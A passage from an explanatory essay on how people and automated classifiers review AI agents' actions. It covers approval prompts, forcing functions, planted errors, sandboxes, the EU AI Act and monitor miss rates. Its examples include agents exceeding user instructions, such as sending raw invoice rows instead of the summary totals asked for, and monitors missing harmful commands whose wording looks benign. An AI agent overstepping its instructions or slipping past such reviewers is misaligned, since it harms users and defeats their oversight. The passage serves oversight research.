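A person can read an approval prompt carefully and still approve something harmful if the prompt leaves out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine. To see the problem, the user needs to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

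The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
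| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with each of the last two prompts.

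Prompts that show consequences work better but take longer to read. At the median times, 100 of them would take about 55 minutes, compared with about 27 for 100 short prompts. Few people would tolerate that for every command, so this design makes most sense after software has handled the routine actions. Unsafe actions would then be much rarer than the 50% in this experiment, and people might start skimming these prompts as they skim the short ones.

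A summary of the consequences can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident mistake could cause the automation bias they want to prevent, so their design links each statement in the summary to the recorded steps behind it. The summaries in the experiment were always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Nobody has yet tested whether people open the links when a summary is false.

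### Making reviewers think before they agree

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them. It analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to choose their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

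When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups picked its wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm.

Overall, the forcing groups scored about the same as the others (57% right, compared with 56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when the AI was right, the forcing groups were right about 67% of the time and the others about 72%. The extra thought seems to have led people to reject some good suggestions too. Forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice. The participants also found the forcing interfaces more complex, which would matter to a company worried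 about losing users.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied the idea to plans by having 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about what the plan assumed, others considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, and others did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse.

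The question about assumptions may have worked because agents often fill gaps in a request with assumptions. If an agent were asked to clean up old branches, the question would draw attention to its assumption that "old branches" includes those on the shared server. But people thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

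### Failures in training, accountability and planted errors

People may check a machine more carefully after they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with a simulated industrial process and an aid that diagnosed faults. Trainees who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. Similarly, in the coding experiment, people fixed more silent defects after learning how they had done on earlier tasks. Neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts once the machine is again right nearly every time.

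The evidence on accountability is mixed. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The earlier study of professional pilots found no significant effect, perhaps because pilots are already accountable for a great deal and a reminder in a simulator added little. The effect on someone approving an agent's actions probably depends on what they are accountable for. A company that measures how much work its engineers finish gives them a reason to approve quickly. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing such targets and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval.

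Planted errors could both give reviewers practice and measure their attention. Airport security software similarly adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The same could work with an approval prompt, provided the harness never runs the planted command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could respond to a missed item with a break, a change of task or more training.

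Planting errors also makes them less rare, which should help people look for them. If 2 in 1,000 real prompts are dangerous and the harness adds 20 planted ones, the dangerous share rises from 0.2% to about 2.2%. But planted items take attention from real work, and reviewers might learn to recognise them. Measuring one person this way is also slow. With a true catch rate of 13.6%, even 100 planted commands would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and showing that many at a rate of 20 per 1,000 real prompts would take 5,000 real prompts. Measuring a whole team could give a company a useful figure much sooner. It would also reduce the risk, raised by Mitchell and colleagues, that managers use the data to monitor individual workers.

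Anthropic's test doesn't show whether regular planting would improve attention. Any company that already runs such tests could find out with a fairly cheap experiment.

### Depending less on review

All these remedies need somebody to notice a problem in time. Backups and narrow permissions don't.

The reviewer in the earlier example lets through about 8.6 of an agent's 10 mistakes. If all of those are destructive and backups can fully reverse nine in ten, about 0.9 do lasting damage. Without backups, the reviewer would have to catch more than 91% of the mistakes to get the same result, which no group of human reviewers did in the experiments described here.

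Undo is less reliable than this suggests, because someone has to notice that something needs undoing. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of what each command changed and lets it reverse the change. Across the 102 tasks with hidden harm, the agent reversed something in 66 runs. Of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. Undo also can't recall a password that has already left the computer. Backups let the user recover from a loss discovered days later, as long as the old copies still exist and the agent can't reach them.

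Narrow permissions prevent some mistakes. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Users can also turn on a sandbox that isolates its commands from the rest of the disk and the network. The agent needs fewer approval prompts within those limits, which also saves effort.

However, a boundary around a folder doesn't protect what is inside it. If Baude had started Claude in the folder that held all his teaching materials, the syllabus would have been inside the boundary. He could have copied the old notes into a new folder and given Claude only that, but the people who most need protection are those who wouldn't foresee the accident. Anthropic also notes that sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new ability needs its own settings and some tasks need network access. Someone who tires of adjusting a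 sandbox may remove it, much as people switch off prompts.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. The Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law.

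The requirement does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, legislators postponed the rules on high-risk systems this year, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An assistant that updates page numbers would not ordinarily count as high-risk, so even then Article 14 would do little to help someone in Baude's position.

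Critics doubt that overseers can do what such rules expect. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do, with little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision. The evidence supports them especially on awareness, since people whom Skitka told to verify did not review more carefully, and neither did developers who knew about security problems. Specific training helped Skitka's students somewhat, so awareness can be useful, but a supplier could meet a duty to raise it by adding a paragraph to the manual.

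The duty to make override possible may matter more, because it affects how the system is designed. A supplier who takes it seriously would have to show overseers what an action will do and leave them time to stop it. Regulators could go further and ask companies to measure how many planted errors their overseers catch. That would test whether the oversight works, although companies would have an incentive to plant easy errors.

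### Does an automated reviewer only move the problem?

People tend to stop watching automated systems that are usually right, and an automated reviewer is one of these. Users who once skimmed prompts may now review nothing, assuming auto mode will catch whatever matters. When it misses something, they will be less familiar with the work than before. A flaw in the classifier would also affect all its users at once, whereas human reviewers have lapses at different times.

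The main reply is that developers can test an automated reviewer far more thoroughly than a person. They can show it thousands of dangerous commands, find out which kinds it misses, and improve it for every user. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic reports that its subsequent changes cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Developers have no comparable way to test and improve the judgment of a million separate users. With an automated reviewer in place, people can audit a small sample of its decisions and take time over each one, instead of answering prompts in the middle of other work.

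Whether people's trust in the classifier is complacent depends on how reliable it is on work like theirs. The published results vary too much to give a single figure for this. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the test with human reviewers and 17% of the real overreach. It did much worse in the outside test with other companies' models when the command's wording didn't show that anything was wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

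As with a better agent, users could cancel the gain by handing over more work. The testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so the same number would get through if auto mode checked nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. At the 17% miss rate for real overreach, about five times as many would be enough. Someone who used to watch one agent for an afternoon and now leaves ten running overnight could easily exceed that.
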